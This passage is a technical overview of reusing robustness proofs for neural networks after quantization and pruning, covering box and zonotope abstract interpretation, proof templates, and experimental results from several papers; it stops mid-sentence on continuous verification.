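# Reusing neural network proofs after quantization, pruning and other approximation

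## Neural network proofs and what compression does to them

Neural network verification proves how a network behaves on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or a few altered pixels, don't change a classifier's answer. Such proofs matter most for networks in vehicles and medical devices, where memory, power and response time are also limited. Developers therefore compress a network before they install it, by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization) or deleting weights that contribute little (pruning).

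A compressed network is a different mathematical function from the verified original. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) point out that almost every verifier has to start again after even a slight change to the weights. In their experiments, an ordinary verifier took about 150 seconds per image to check a classifier of roughly 9,000 neurons against one kind of attack, and about as long again for each compressed version. This repeated work is why researchers want to reuse some of the first proof for the next network.

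### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network computes in layers. A layer receives a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In most of this literature that function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$N_i(x) = \max(Ax + b,\ 0).$$

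Each entry is a neuron. The network N chains L such layers. Its last layer, usually without a ReLU, outputs one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. For a chosen layer k, the *prefix* is the network up to and including layer k, and the *suffix* is everything after it. Experiments mostly use small images from MNIST, which has 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. The networks are also small, and a common benchmark has seven layers of 200 neurons each.

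A *query* is one verification task: a region of inputs, and a property that every output from that region must satisfy. In a *local robustness* query the region surrounds one particular image, and the property is that every input in it receives the same label as that image. The *margin* puts a number on this. It is the smallest amount by which the score of the correct class y exceeds any other score, anywhere in the region I:

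$$\text{margin} = \min_{z \in I}\ \min_{i \neq y}\ \big(N(z)_y - N(z)_i\big).$$

If the margin is positive, the query holds. Its size matters too, because compression can eat into it.

### Attack models, and why one image yields hundreds of queries

The region depends on what an attacker may do. In the simplest model, called L∞, the attacker may change every pixel by up to some ε, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The region contains every image that can result, so there is one region, and hence one query, per original image.

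In a patch attack, the attacker can set the pixels in a small square to any values but cannot change the rest of the image. A 2×2 square fits into a 28×28 image in 27 × 27 = 729 positions, and each position is a separate region to verify. A CIFAR-10 image has 31 × 31 = 961 positions. An image counts as robust only if the verifier proves the query for every position. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) used a verifier that proved 97.0% of the individual patch queries for an MNIST network, but only 81.0% of the images counted as robust. For a CIFAR-10 network, the two figures were 42.2% and 29.0%.

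The number of pixel sets to check becomes unmanageable when the attacker may change any few pixels, not necessarily neighbours (the L0 model). An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form about 80 million different sets of three. Ugare and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets per image and separately checked all 1,140 triples from a 5×4 block in the middle, so neither experiment proves robustness against every triple. Newer methods cover the triples with fewer, larger sets, because a network that withstands arbitrary changes to 100 pixels also withstands changes to any three of them. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) still had to cap their workload at 75,000 queries per image in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*.

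Rotation produces many queries for a different reason. Rotating an image requires interpolation between pixels, and the set of all images produced by rotations of, say, −5 to 5 degrees has no simple formula. Verifiers enclose that set in a box of pixel intervals. For a wide range of angles the box is so loose that the proof fails, so researchers divide the range into slices and verify each one. Fischer and colleagues did this for a region that combined rotation of up to 2 degrees with small changes in contrast and brightness. The verifier succeeded on 73% of images with 4 slices and 95% with 10, but using 10 slices took more than twelve times as long. Ugare and colleagues also study a brightness attack, in which every pixel brighter than some threshold may rise to any value up to full white while the others stay fixed.

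All the queries for one image share a network and a property, and their regions are similar, which makes reuse plausible.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if, whenever it returns "true", every input in the region satisfies the property. A sound verifier is also *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every query with either a proof or a counterexample. Complete verifiers typically translate the network into constraints for a solver, or split the region into ever smaller cases. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so complete verifiers can take impractically long in the worst case.

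Incomplete verifiers are sound and run faster than complete ones, but they may return "unknown" for a property that holds. An "unknown" is therefore not evidence that an attack exists. Some certificates are statistical and hold only with a stated probability.

### Pushing a box through a layer

Most incomplete verifiers use *abstract interpretation*. The verifier encloses the input region in a simple shape, then computes for each layer in turn a shape guaranteed to contain every value the layer's neurons can take. If every point in the last shape satisfies the property, so does every output the network can produce from the input region.

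The simplest shape is a *box*, which holds one interval per neuron. Ugare and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, where x₁ lies between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4. The first layer computes

$$x_3 = 5x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad x_4 = 5x_1 - 5x_2.$$

The smallest possible x₃ comes from the two smallest inputs, 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and the largest from the two largest, 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. In x₄ the x₂ term is subtracted, so the largest x₂ gives the minimum, 0 − 2 = −2, and the smallest x₂ gives the maximum, 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. These two intervals form the new box. The verifier then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval, which leaves the interval for x₃ unchanged and reduces the one for x₄ to the single point 0. It repeats the procedure until it has an interval for every score, and the proof succeeds if the lower end for the correct class lies above the upper end for every other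 class.

Neither interval in the example crosses zero, so one neuron is on and the other is off for the entire region. Such neurons are *stable*. A neuron with an interval from −1 to 1 would be unstable, because the ReLU would pass some inputs through and cut others to zero, and the verifier would have to allow for both. Unstable neurons cause nearly all the loss of precision at ReLU layers.

Boxes also lose precision in the affine step, because they treat neurons as independent. If the two input intervals are swapped, so that x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1, then x₃ runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and x₄ from 1 to 2, and both neurons are on. The property that x₃ is at least as large as x₄ holds, since x₃ − x₄ = 10x₂, which is never negative. But the intervals for x₃ and x₄ alone allow any difference from −0.5 to 1.5, so a box verifier returns "unknown".

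### What zonotopes add

A *zonotope* fixes this by recording where each neuron's variation comes from. It describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which each range from −1 to 1 and can be shared between neurons. In the swapped example, x₃ = 2 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ and x₄ = 1.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂. Subtracting x₄ from x₃ cancels ε₁ and leaves 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, which ranges from 0 to 1, so the proof succeeds. Affine steps are exact on zonotopes, and so is the ReLU of a stable neuron.

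For an unstable neuron with input x between l and u, the verifier DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), introduced, replaces the bent ReLU curve with a sloping strip:

$$y = \lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

This slope gives the strip the smallest area. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through the interval from −1 to 1, where λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25. The strip has half the area of the corresponding box and preserves the link between input and output, but on its own it allows y to be as low as −0.5, even though a ReLU output is never negative. Each unstable neuron adds one noise symbol, so the analysis slows as regions grow. Singh and colleagues nevertheless verified 97% of their test queries at ε = 0.1 on a network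 with 88,500 hidden neurons, in 133 seconds on average. DeepZ became the standard baseline for much of the work on proof reuse.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization replaces real-valued weights with values from a short list. The usual scheme, in the form that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out, relates a stored integer q to the real number r it stands for by

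$$r = S\,(q - Z).$$

S is the *scale*, the distance between neighbouring representable values, and Z is the *zero point*, the integer that represents exactly 0. If a layer's largest weight is 1.27 in absolute value, 8-bit integers from −127 to 127 with a zero point of 0 give a scale of 0.01. A weight of 0.734 then becomes the integer 73, which represents 0.73, and rounding changes no weight by more than 0.005. But if the layer also has one outlier of 12.7, the scale rises to 0.1 and 0.734 becomes 0.7. Jacob and colleagues list such outliers among the common reasons why simple quantization after training fails. A nonzero zero point helps when the values are unevenly distributed around zero.

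The common formats are float16, which stores floating-point numbers in 16 bits instead of the usual 32, and the integer formats int16 and int8, which have about 65,000 and 256 levels. Quantization schemes also differ in whether the device computes with the short integers or only stores them. In *weight-only* quantization, the device converts the stored integers back to floating point before it computes. Ugare and colleagues use this method, which produces an ordinary ReLU network with slightly different weights that any existing verifier can read. The scheme of Jacob and colleagues also quantizes the *activations*, the values that pass between layers. The device multiplies 8-bit integers, sums the products in a 32-bit accumulator, scales the sum down, rounds it, and clamps it to the range from 0 to 255. Each neuron's output then rises in steps up to a maximum, unlike a ReLU, so a verifier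 that handles only affine operations and ReLUs does not describe it correctly.

Pruning removes parts of a network. Ugare and colleagues set the smallest 10% of the weights in each fully connected layer to zero, then repeated the step until up to 90% were gone. Developers often retrain a network after pruning to recover lost accuracy, which also changes the remaining weights. Pruning can also remove whole neurons. A region stored for the original layer then has the wrong number of dimensions, unless the neuron stays in place with its weights set to zero.

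### Three answers to an outdated proof

A proof by abstract interpretation is a sequence of computed shapes, each of which depends on the weights. If the weight from x₁ to x₃ in the first example is raised from 5 to 6, x₃ can reach 2.6, which is outside the interval that the old proof relied on. The property may well still hold, but the old proof no longer establishes it. Fine rounding does not guarantee that the property holds, either. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) constructs a tiny network that is robust around a given input with one or three fractional bits, but vulnerable to attack with two.

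Everyone in this literature accepts that some new work is necessary. They disagree about what to do with the old.

Some methods reuse part of the old proof after rechecking it. Ugare and colleagues store *templates*, which are regions at an intermediate layer that guarantee the property, while *MUC-G4* (2025) stores contradictions that a solver found in the original network. Both methods test what they stored against the new weights and use ordinary verification wherever that test fails, so an outdated template or contradiction can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate.

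Another approach keeps the old proof and bounds the difference between the original and quantized networks' outputs. *QEBVerif* (2022) and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) compute such bounds over an entire input region. If no score can change by more than δ, the correct score falls by at most δ and a rival rises by at most δ, so any margin above 2δ stays positive. This argument requires a lower bound on the original margin, which a verifier that reports only "verified" does not provide.

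The remaining approach is to set the old proof aside and verify the compressed network itself, in the integer arithmetic that the device runs. Giacobbe and colleagues argue for this because robustness does not transfer reliably between the original and compressed networks in either direction. However, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that exact verification with bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard. The class PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger.

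The appeal of reuse depends first on how often old proof objects still apply. *MUC-G4* reports that a relatively high share of the stored contradictions remain valid for quantized networks, whereas pruning disturbs the pattern of active neurons more and makes the search more computationally demanding. Results from Das and colleagues are much less encouraging. They measured how often a template covered new queries on the same network, without compression. Under a fixed reuse policy, the share ranged from 0% to 89% depending on the dataset, the training method and the kind of shape. Compression adds another source of mismatch.

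Building and checking templates takes time, so reuse does not always make verification faster. On quantized networks, Ugare and colleagues measured a median speedup of 1.55x and a maximum of 4.1x, not counting the time to create the templates. They tested only networks trained for robustness, because the baseline verifier mostly failed on others. Das and colleagues found that the fixed policy made verification up to 14% slower where matches were rare.

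The deepest disagreement is over which network the guarantee covers. Ugare and colleagues certify int8 networks as 8-bit weights in floating-point computation, but a phone that runs the same weights in integer arithmetic computes a different function. Debbas and colleagues include the rounding and clamping of activations in their bounds, which brings the guarantee closer to such a device. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the network as mathematically defined and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed one, even without compression, because the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. If they are right, the original proof already had a gap before quantization, and no method of reuse can close it.

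## Sharing one proof among many inputs of the same network

Researchers first used templates on a single uncompressed network. In *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021), Sprecher, Fischer and colleagues wanted to speed up the hundreds of queries that one image can produce. Fischer and colleagues published the later version of this work in 2022 as *Shared Certificates*. This setting is simpler than compression because the weights stay the same, so a template, once proved, remains valid for every later query with the same property.

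### Why different regions end up nested

Two input regions can be nested at a later layer even though neither contains the other at the input. The first layer of the small network from the last section computes x₃ = 5x₁ + 5x₂ and x₄ = 5x₁ − 5x₂, then applies a ReLU. For an image with pixels 0.05 and 0.35, an L∞ attacker with ε = 0.05 can reach any x₁ from 0 to 0.1 and any x₂ from 0.3 to 0.4. After the ReLU, x₃ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and x₄ is 0. A second attacker can change only the first pixel, but can set it anywhere from 0 to 0.14, past the L∞ attacker's limit of 0.1. For this attacker, x₃ lies between 1.75 and 2.45, and x₄ is again 0. The second attacker's box of x₃ and x₄ values lies inside the first's, so any proof that starts from the first box covers both attackers.

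Fischer and colleagues call this *proof subsumption*, and it is common in real networks. The 2021 experiment used 1,000 MNIST images that a network with five layers of 100 neurons provably classifies correctly under an L∞ attack. Sprecher and colleagues placed a 2×2 patch at two random positions in each image and compared the patch boxes with the L∞ box at an intermediate layer. The L∞ box contained 73% of the patch boxes with ε = 0.1 and 77% with ε = 0.2. In the 2022 version, the share on a small MNIST network ranges from 61% to 87% and rises with depth. These shares are surprisingly high, since a patch attacker can turn a black pixel white, while an L∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can change each pixel by at most 0.1.

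There are two explanations. A network turns pixels into increasingly abstract features, so images that look alike to a person produce neuron values that become more similar with depth. The verifier's imprecision also contributes, because looser shapes overlap more. This second effect is limited because proofs fail when the shapes are too loose, and the experiment included only images with a successful L∞ proof.

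Shapes from two *different* images are rarely nested. Sprecher and colleagues paired images whose neuron values were close at an intermediate layer and compared their L∞ boxes for ε = 0.1. At the fifth layer, 88% of these pairs overlapped in at least nine tenths of the neurons, compared with 14% of random pairs of the same digit and 1% of pairs chosen entirely at random. Some of that overlap comes from choosing pairs with close neuron values. Containment was much rarer. Only 6% of the similar pairs had one box containing the other in at least nine tenths of the neurons, and a template has to contain the query in every neuron. Sharing a proof between several attacks on one image is therefore much easier than sharing it between images.

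All these networks were trained to be robust. In an ordinary network, a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies can produce very different neuron values from the original, in which case the similarity no longer holds.

### Building and using a template

Let S be the shape that the verifier computes at layer k for some query. A template T is *valid* if the verifier can prove the property through the suffix, starting from T. The aim is to choose at most m valid templates with the highest possible *coverage rate*,

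$$\rho = \Pr\big[\,S \subseteq T \text{ for at least one stored template } T\,\big],$$

over the queries that are likely to come. Papers also call ρ the match, containment or subsumption rate. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method for a single image uses a shortcut:

1. A binary search finds the largest ε for which the verifier can prove the image robust against an L∞ attack.
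2. The verifier pushes this L∞ region through the first k layers and draws the smallest box around the resulting zonotope.
3. The box contains points that the zonotope did not, so the proof through the suffix may now fail. If it does, a second binary search shrinks all sides of the box by a common factor until the proof succeeds again.
4. The verifier stores the box as a template for layer k.

The swapped example from the last section needs step 3. Its zonotope was tight enough to prove the property, but the box around it, with x₃ from 1.5 to 2.5 and x₄ from 1 to 2, includes the point (1.5, 2), where x₃ is smaller than x₄ and the property fails. Halving both sides gives intervals from 1.75 to 2.25 and from 1.25 to 1.75. The smallest x₃ now equals the largest x₄, so the property holds throughout the box. But this template is too small to contain the zonotope it came from, so it would not match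 the query that produced it.

The verifier runs a new query through the first k layers as usual. If the resulting zonotope lies inside a template, the verifier stops and reports the property as proved. Otherwise it continues from that zonotope. With templates at layers 2 and 3, it checks after layer 2 and, if that check fails, computes layer 3 and checks again.

For any input in the query's region, the values at layer k lie in S, because the verifier is sound. S lies inside T, and every point of T leads to an output with the property. This argument doesn't depend on how T was found, so even a random guess would work, provided that the verifier proves it through the suffix. The L∞ proof is just a good way to find a large box in the right place. Different programs can prove the templates and handle the queries.

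The fallback also preserves precision, because an unmatched query continues from its own zonotope rather than from the looser template. Every query that the ordinary verifier can prove is therefore still proved. A valid template contains no points that violate the property, so a violating query can never match, and the coverage rate cannot exceed the share of robust queries.

### Why templates are boxes

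Since the verifier works with zonotopes, storing a zonotope would seem natural, and it would make step 3 unnecessary. The obstacle is the containment check. If neuron i has the centre aᵢ and the multiples Aᵢⱼ of the noise symbols, its value ranges over

$$a_i - \sum_j |A_{ij}| \quad\text{to}\quad a_i + \sum_j |A_{ij}|.$$

To test a zonotope against a box, the verifier computes these limits and compares each with the corresponding side of the box. A layer with d neurons requires 2d comparisons, so a layer with 200 neurons requires 400.

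No comparably fast test exists for whether one zonotope lies inside another. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, describe the problem as inherently co-NP-hard, so a fast method that is right in every case is very unlikely. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, note that most existing algorithms are exact and take time exponential in the number of noise symbols, unless the zonotopes have special structure. They add that containment is easy to check when the outer shape is described by a list of inequalities, because it's enough to maximise the left-hand side of each one over the inner shape and compare the result with the bound. A box needs only two inequalities per neuron, whereas a zonotope may need exponentially many.

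Approximate tests run in polynomial time, but the one that Eisenbrand and colleagues present is reliable only up to a factor that grows like √(d/log d), which is about 6 for a layer of 200 neurons, before constants. When it reports "inside", the query is certain, up to a small chance of error, to fit only into an enlarged copy of the template, which may not verify. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) gives a more promising test, with linear conditions that guarantee containment when they hold but can fail even when the query is contained. A missed match only wastes time, so this test would keep template reuse sound, and Kulmburg and colleagues call it fast and consistently reliable in practice. The verifier would still have to solve an optimisation problem for every query, and that would have to be faster than pushing the query through the last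 few layers.

### Patch attacks

The main experiments covered 2×2 patches on 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had seven layers of 200 neurons or nine layers of 500, all with robust training against patches. Zonotope propagation served both as the baseline and as the verifier for templates. For the seven-layer networks, the coverage rate and the time per image depended on the layer at which Sprecher and colleagues placed a single template:

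| Template at layer | MNIST coverage | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.10 s | – | 3.27 s |
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.94 s | 0.1% | 2.98 s |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.15 s | 27.1% | 2.53 s |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.22 s | 33.7% | 2.32 s |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.41 s | 34.4% | 2.47 s |

The times include building the template. On MNIST, moving the template from layer 2 to layer 3 raised coverage by more than eight percentage points but made verification slightly slower, because every matched query passed through one more layer. Moving it past layer 3 hardly improved coverage.

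Coverage on CIFAR-10 is low mainly because only 42.2% of those patch queries were provable. The template at layer 3 covered about 80% of the provable ones. On the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, 60.9% of queries were provable but templates covered only 34.2% of all queries, so they missed nearly half of the provable ones.

For the final comparison, Sprecher and colleagues stored templates at both layers 2 and 3. This cut the time by 18% to 51% across the four networks. The coverage rates were 93% to 94% on MNIST and about 34% on CIFAR-10.

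These speedups are smaller than the coverage would allow if templates added no computation. On the seven-layer MNIST network, a match at layer 2 skips five of the seven layers. If all layers took equally long, matching 85.6% of the queries there would save 61% of the work, a speedup of 2.6 times. The measured speedup with that template was 1.8 times. Part of the gap must come from the binary searches. An L∞ region changes all 784 pixels, so its zonotope starts with 784 noise symbols, whereas a patch query starts with four. Each search step therefore takes much more arithmetic than one of the queries the search is meant to speed up.

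On CIFAR-10 with a template at layer 1, only one query in a thousand matched, yet verification was 9% faster than the baseline. Matching can't explain that speedup, so some of the gain in the other CIFAR-10 rows probably has another cause.

More templates raised coverage but didn't necessarily save time. In a separate test on the seven-layer MNIST network, Sprecher and colleagues gave each template its own part of the image and searched for the largest ε in that part alone. One template for the whole image covered 94.1% of the queries and took 1.11 seconds. Two templates, one for the 6×6 centre and one for the border, covered 94.6% and took 1.41 seconds. Four templates, one per quarter of the image, covered 95.0% but took 3.49 seconds, longer than the 2.14 seconds of ordinary verification.

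### Rotation, contrast and brightness

Template reuse worked better for geometric changes. The test again used 100 MNIST images and the seven-layer architecture, with the combined region from the last section, which allows contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1% as well as rotation. Das and colleagues count n³ queries per image when this region is split by n, so splitting by 4, 6, 8 and 10 takes 64, 216, 512 and 1,000 queries.

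With a split of 4, one L∞ template at each of layers 2 and 3 covered 73.1% of the queries and cut the time per image from 3.06 to 1.87 seconds, a 1.6x speedup. With a split of 10, the templates covered 94.9% and cut the time from 38.50 to 13.38 seconds, a 2.9x speedup. Smaller slices fit into the template more easily, and the work of making it is spread over a thousand queries.

The MNIST patch experiment had about the same coverage and 729 queries per image, but the speedup was at most a factor of two. This is probably because its queries are faster, so skipping one saves less time. Dividing the baseline times by the number of queries gives about 3 milliseconds for a patch and 38 for a geometric slice. Most of the pixels can vary in the box around a rotated image, so a query there takes about as long as a step in the search for a template.

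In a harder test, Sprecher and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 40 degrees either way and cut the range into 200 slices. No single L∞ region around the original image comes close to covering all of these, so they centred the templates on rotated copies of the image, spaced evenly over the range. One template covered 38.0% of the slices, two covered 41.1% and three covered 58.5%. Here the extra templates did eventually save time. Ordinary verification took 11.79 seconds, compared with 9.15 with one template and 8.34 with three, although two were marginally slower than one. Only 15% of the images were provably robust over the whole range, even though the verifier could prove robustness for 82.1% of the individual slices.

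### Templates built in advance from training images

So far every image has needed its own template. The more ambitious version builds templates once, from the training images, and reuses them on new images. Each new image has a single, ordinary L∞ query, so a template built specifically for it would not be reused enough to justify the computation.

Since the shape for one image rarely contains the shape for another, a useful template must be larger than any single shape. Sprecher and colleagues first checked whether such templates could be valid. They took groups of up to six similar images, drew the smallest box around all their shapes at an intermediate layer, and tried to verify the box with an exact solver. This succeeded for 96% to 97% of the groups on a fully connected network and 94% on a convolutional one. A few groups needed extra constraints to remove corners of the box that prevented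 a proof.

The full procedure extends this idea to the training set, separately for each digit. The verifier computes the layer-k shape of every training image it can prove robust, and a clustering algorithm sorts the shapes into groups of about 50. Two shapes count as close if the box around both is easy to verify. This works better than plain distance but requires a call to the exact solver for each pair, so the procedure compares each shape only with its nearest neighbours. It then encloses each group in a box and keeps the boxes that the solver can verify. It tries to merge neighbouring boxes, starting with the closest, and accepts a merger only if the larger box still verifies. It keeps up to 25 of the remaining boxes, choosing those that contain the most training shapes. Finally, it widens each one by 5% per neuron, up to ten times, for as long as the proof holds.

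When a box fails, the solver returns a counterexample, a point in the box that leads to a wrong answer. The procedure can then cut off the counterexample with a flat boundary that separates it from the training shapes. A box with such cuts is called a *star*. In the swapped example, the cut x₄ − x₃ ≤ 0 would make the full-size box valid. Containment remains easy to check because each cut adds only one inequality, though every cut makes the check slower.

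On the five-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, box templates at layers 3 and 4 covered 60.6% of the MNIST test images for ε = 0.05 and 49.2% for ε = 0.1, even though these images weren't used to make the templates. The time saved was much smaller. Verifying the whole test set took 241 seconds instead of 292 for ε = 0.05, a speedup of 1.21 times, and 258 instead of 292 for ε = 0.1. By the time an image matches a template at layer 3 or 4, most of the work of verifying it is already done. Star templates raised coverage to 65.2% and 54.5%, but they were slower to check, which cancelled the gain in coverage. For ε = 0.05, they took six seconds longer than boxes. None of these times includes building the templates.

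An exact solver proves the templates, so a match could in principle certify an image that zonotope propagation alone can't. Sprecher and colleagues looked for such cases and found none.

### Why convolutional layers delay matching

It is harder for an L∞ template to contain a patch query in a convolutional layer than in a fully connected one, because each convolutional neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer rather than all of it. Suppose, as a simplification, that all of a neuron's weights have the same size w and that a patch attacker can change each of four pixels by up to 1. The patch then shifts the neuron's input by up to 4w. In a fully connected first layer on MNIST, an L∞ attack shifts the input by up to 784εw, which matches the patch's shift when ε is about 0.005. In a convolution with a 3×3 window, the L∞ attack shifts the input by at most 9εw, so ε would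 have to be about 0.44 to match the patch. Few images are provably robust to a change that large. Each neuron depends on more of the image as the windows of successive layers combine, but this takes several layers.

The measurements fit this picture. On a convolutional MNIST network, only 10%, 14% and 20% of patch shapes lay inside the L∞ shape for ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with the 73% and 77% on the fully connected network. Different images fared no better. Among similar images, the share of pairs that overlapped in nine tenths of the neurons was 7% after the second layer and 1% after the fourth, and it recovered to 43% only in the fully connected layers near the end. (After the first layer nearly all pairs overlapped, even unrelated ones, because the boxes there were so loose.)

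Layer width is another problem. The first convolutional layer of that network has 25,088 neurons, and Sprecher and colleagues considered the convolutional layers too wide for building templates. They placed the offline templates after the first fully connected layer, which has 512 neurons. There, the templates covered 35.2% of test images with boxes and 65.1% with stars. For images of the digit 5, stars raised coverage from 6% to 60%. But the verifier had already done the slow part of the work by then. Boxes barely changed the total time, and stars made verification of the 5s about 3% slower than using no templates.

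### Joining images in a complete verifier

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, also join similar images at a middle layer, but they use a complete verifier and don't store templates. Their system, BaVerLy, takes a set of test images and bounds each image's L∞ region separately up to the chosen layer. It then gives the solver a small batch of these bounds, and the solver checks whether any point in the batch leads to a wrong answer.

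The solver's constraints require the point to lie in the box of exactly one image, so joining the images adds no points between the boxes at that layer. A template that encloses a whole group must include those points. If the solver finds no bad point, every image in the batch is robust. If it finds one, BaVerLy uses the constraints to identify the image it belongs to, verifies that image by itself from the first layer on, and resumes the joint proof for the others.

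To choose a batch, BaVerLy runs the unaltered images through the network and groups those that switch similar neurons on and off. If a neuron is on for one image and off for another, it becomes unstable in the joint proof, and the worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. On sets of 100 images from the same class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times faster than verifying the images one by one, and up to 4.1 times faster. It also sped up verification of convolutional networks, by 2.6 to 3.4 times on the larger of the two for MNIST, which it split after the last convolutional layer.

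Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen make three criticisms of shared certificates: building the templates takes hours, the best speedup is only 1.21 times, and incomplete verification leaves many images undecided. The third is well founded, since on one convolutional network zonotope propagation proved 56 of 88 correctly classified images robust, while BaVerLy established that 69 were. The first two apply to templates made in advance from training images, but not to those made on the spot for patches and rotations, which took at most seconds to make and gave speedups of up to 2.9 times.

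The speedups also refer to very different baselines. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, BaVerLy took 4.85 hours for 100 images. Zonotope propagation processed all 10,000 MNIST test images in under five minutes on a network of the same size, though with different training and a different ε. Because complete verification takes so much longer, a joint proof can add much more overhead than a template check and still save time. But BaVerLy's joint proof covers only the images in its batch, and it doesn't store a region that could be used to check later queries or later versions of the network.

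## What must hold for a stored proof to cover a compressed network

On an unchanged network, a template needs only one proof, and that proof covers any later query whose values at layer k fall inside the template. Compression can affect both whether the values fall inside the template and whether the proof holds, because new weights in the prefix change the layer-k values that the same inputs produce, and new weights in the suffix change the scores computed from the same layer-k values.

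### Containment and validity

Let P′ and Q′ be the prefix and suffix of the compressed network, I the input region of a query, and T a template from the original network. T proves the query for the compressed network if two conditions hold:

- *Containment:* P′(x) lies in T for every input x in I.
- *Validity:* Q′(t) has the property for every point t in T.

For any x in I, the point t = P′(x) lies in T by containment, so Q′(t) has the property by validity. Since Q′(t) = Q′(P′(x)) is the compressed network's output for x, the property holds for every input in I.

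The verifier checks whether the shape it computes at layer k lies inside T. Ugare and colleagues prove that their transfer method is sound in this form.

Neither condition involves the original network, so a mistake in the old proof would not affect the certificate for the compressed network. Similarity between the two networks only makes T more likely to work. If the query holds, a suitable template always exists, because the exact set of values that P′ produces on I satisfies both conditions. The stored T may still fail to satisfy them.

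### Each condition can fail alone

The toy network of Ugare and colleagues shows both failures. Its first layer computes x₃ = 5x₁ + 5x₂ and x₄ = 5x₁ − 5x₂. Their template T applies just before the ReLU and allows x₃ from 0.5 to 3.5 and x₄ from −2 to 1. Suppose the margin is 2h₃ − h₄ + 0.5, where h₃ and h₄ are the values of x₃ and x₄ after the ReLU. On T, h₃ is at least 0.5 and h₄ is at most 1, so the margin is at least 2(0.5) − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and T is valid.

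Ugare and colleagues give three queries for this network, here labelled A, B and C. All three lie inside T. The last column shows what happens to x₄ if compression changes one weight from −5 to −6:

| Query | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ = 5x₁ − 5x₂ | x₄ = 5x₁ − 6x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 2.5 | −2 to −1 | −2.4 to −1.3 |
| B | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 1 to 2 | −1 to 0 | −1.25 to −0.15 |
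| C | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.3 | 2.25 to 2.75 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.8 to −0.25 |

This change affects only the prefix, so T stays valid. B and C still match, but A now reaches −2.4 and leaves T. The property still holds for A because h₄ is 0 and h₃ is at least 1.5, which gives a margin of at least 3.5.

Extending T down to x₄ = −2.4 restores the match without a new proof. The ReLU turns every negative x₄ into zero, so each point in the added strip produces the same h₃ and h₄ as some point already in T. For the same reason, the lower end of x₄ could even be minus infinity. A template stored after the ReLU would have avoided the problem, because there A has h₄ = 0 both before and after the change. The upper end of x₃ can also rise without limit, since a larger h₃ only increases the margin. The lower end of x₃ can drop only to just above 0.25, or the upper end of x₄ can rise only to just below 1.5,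 but not both.

Suppose the first layer is restored and compression instead changes the margin to h₃ − h₄ + 0.25. All three queries still lie inside T, but T is no longer valid because the margin is −0.25 at the corner where h₃ = 0.5 and h₄ = 1. The suffix gives a wrong answer at that corner, but no input in the queries leads near it, and their margins are at least 1.75, 1.25 and 2.5. A failed template is therefore not a counterexample, and the verifier has to settle the queries by ordinary verification.

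A failure of containment left one query without a usable template, while the failure of validity affected all three. Widening a template lets it contain more queries but makes it harder to prove. In the last case, a narrower template works. With x₃ from 1 to 3 and x₄ from −2 to 0, the margin is at least 1.25, and all three queries fit. FANC, the transfer algorithm of Ugare and colleagues, widens its templates for each compressed network and then rechecks them.

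### One stored set for every layer

Abstract interpretation computes a set at every layer. A template keeps one of these sets from the old proof, while Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, keep them all. They address automated driving, where engineers repeatedly fine-tune an already verified network, but their conditions apply to any change of weights that leaves the layer sizes the same.

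The stored proof consists of sets S₁, …, Sₙ. The first layer of the original network maps the input region into S₁, each later layer maps the previous set into the next, and Sₙ contains only safe outputs. Let g′₁, …, g′ₙ be the layers of the changed network. The old proof covers it if

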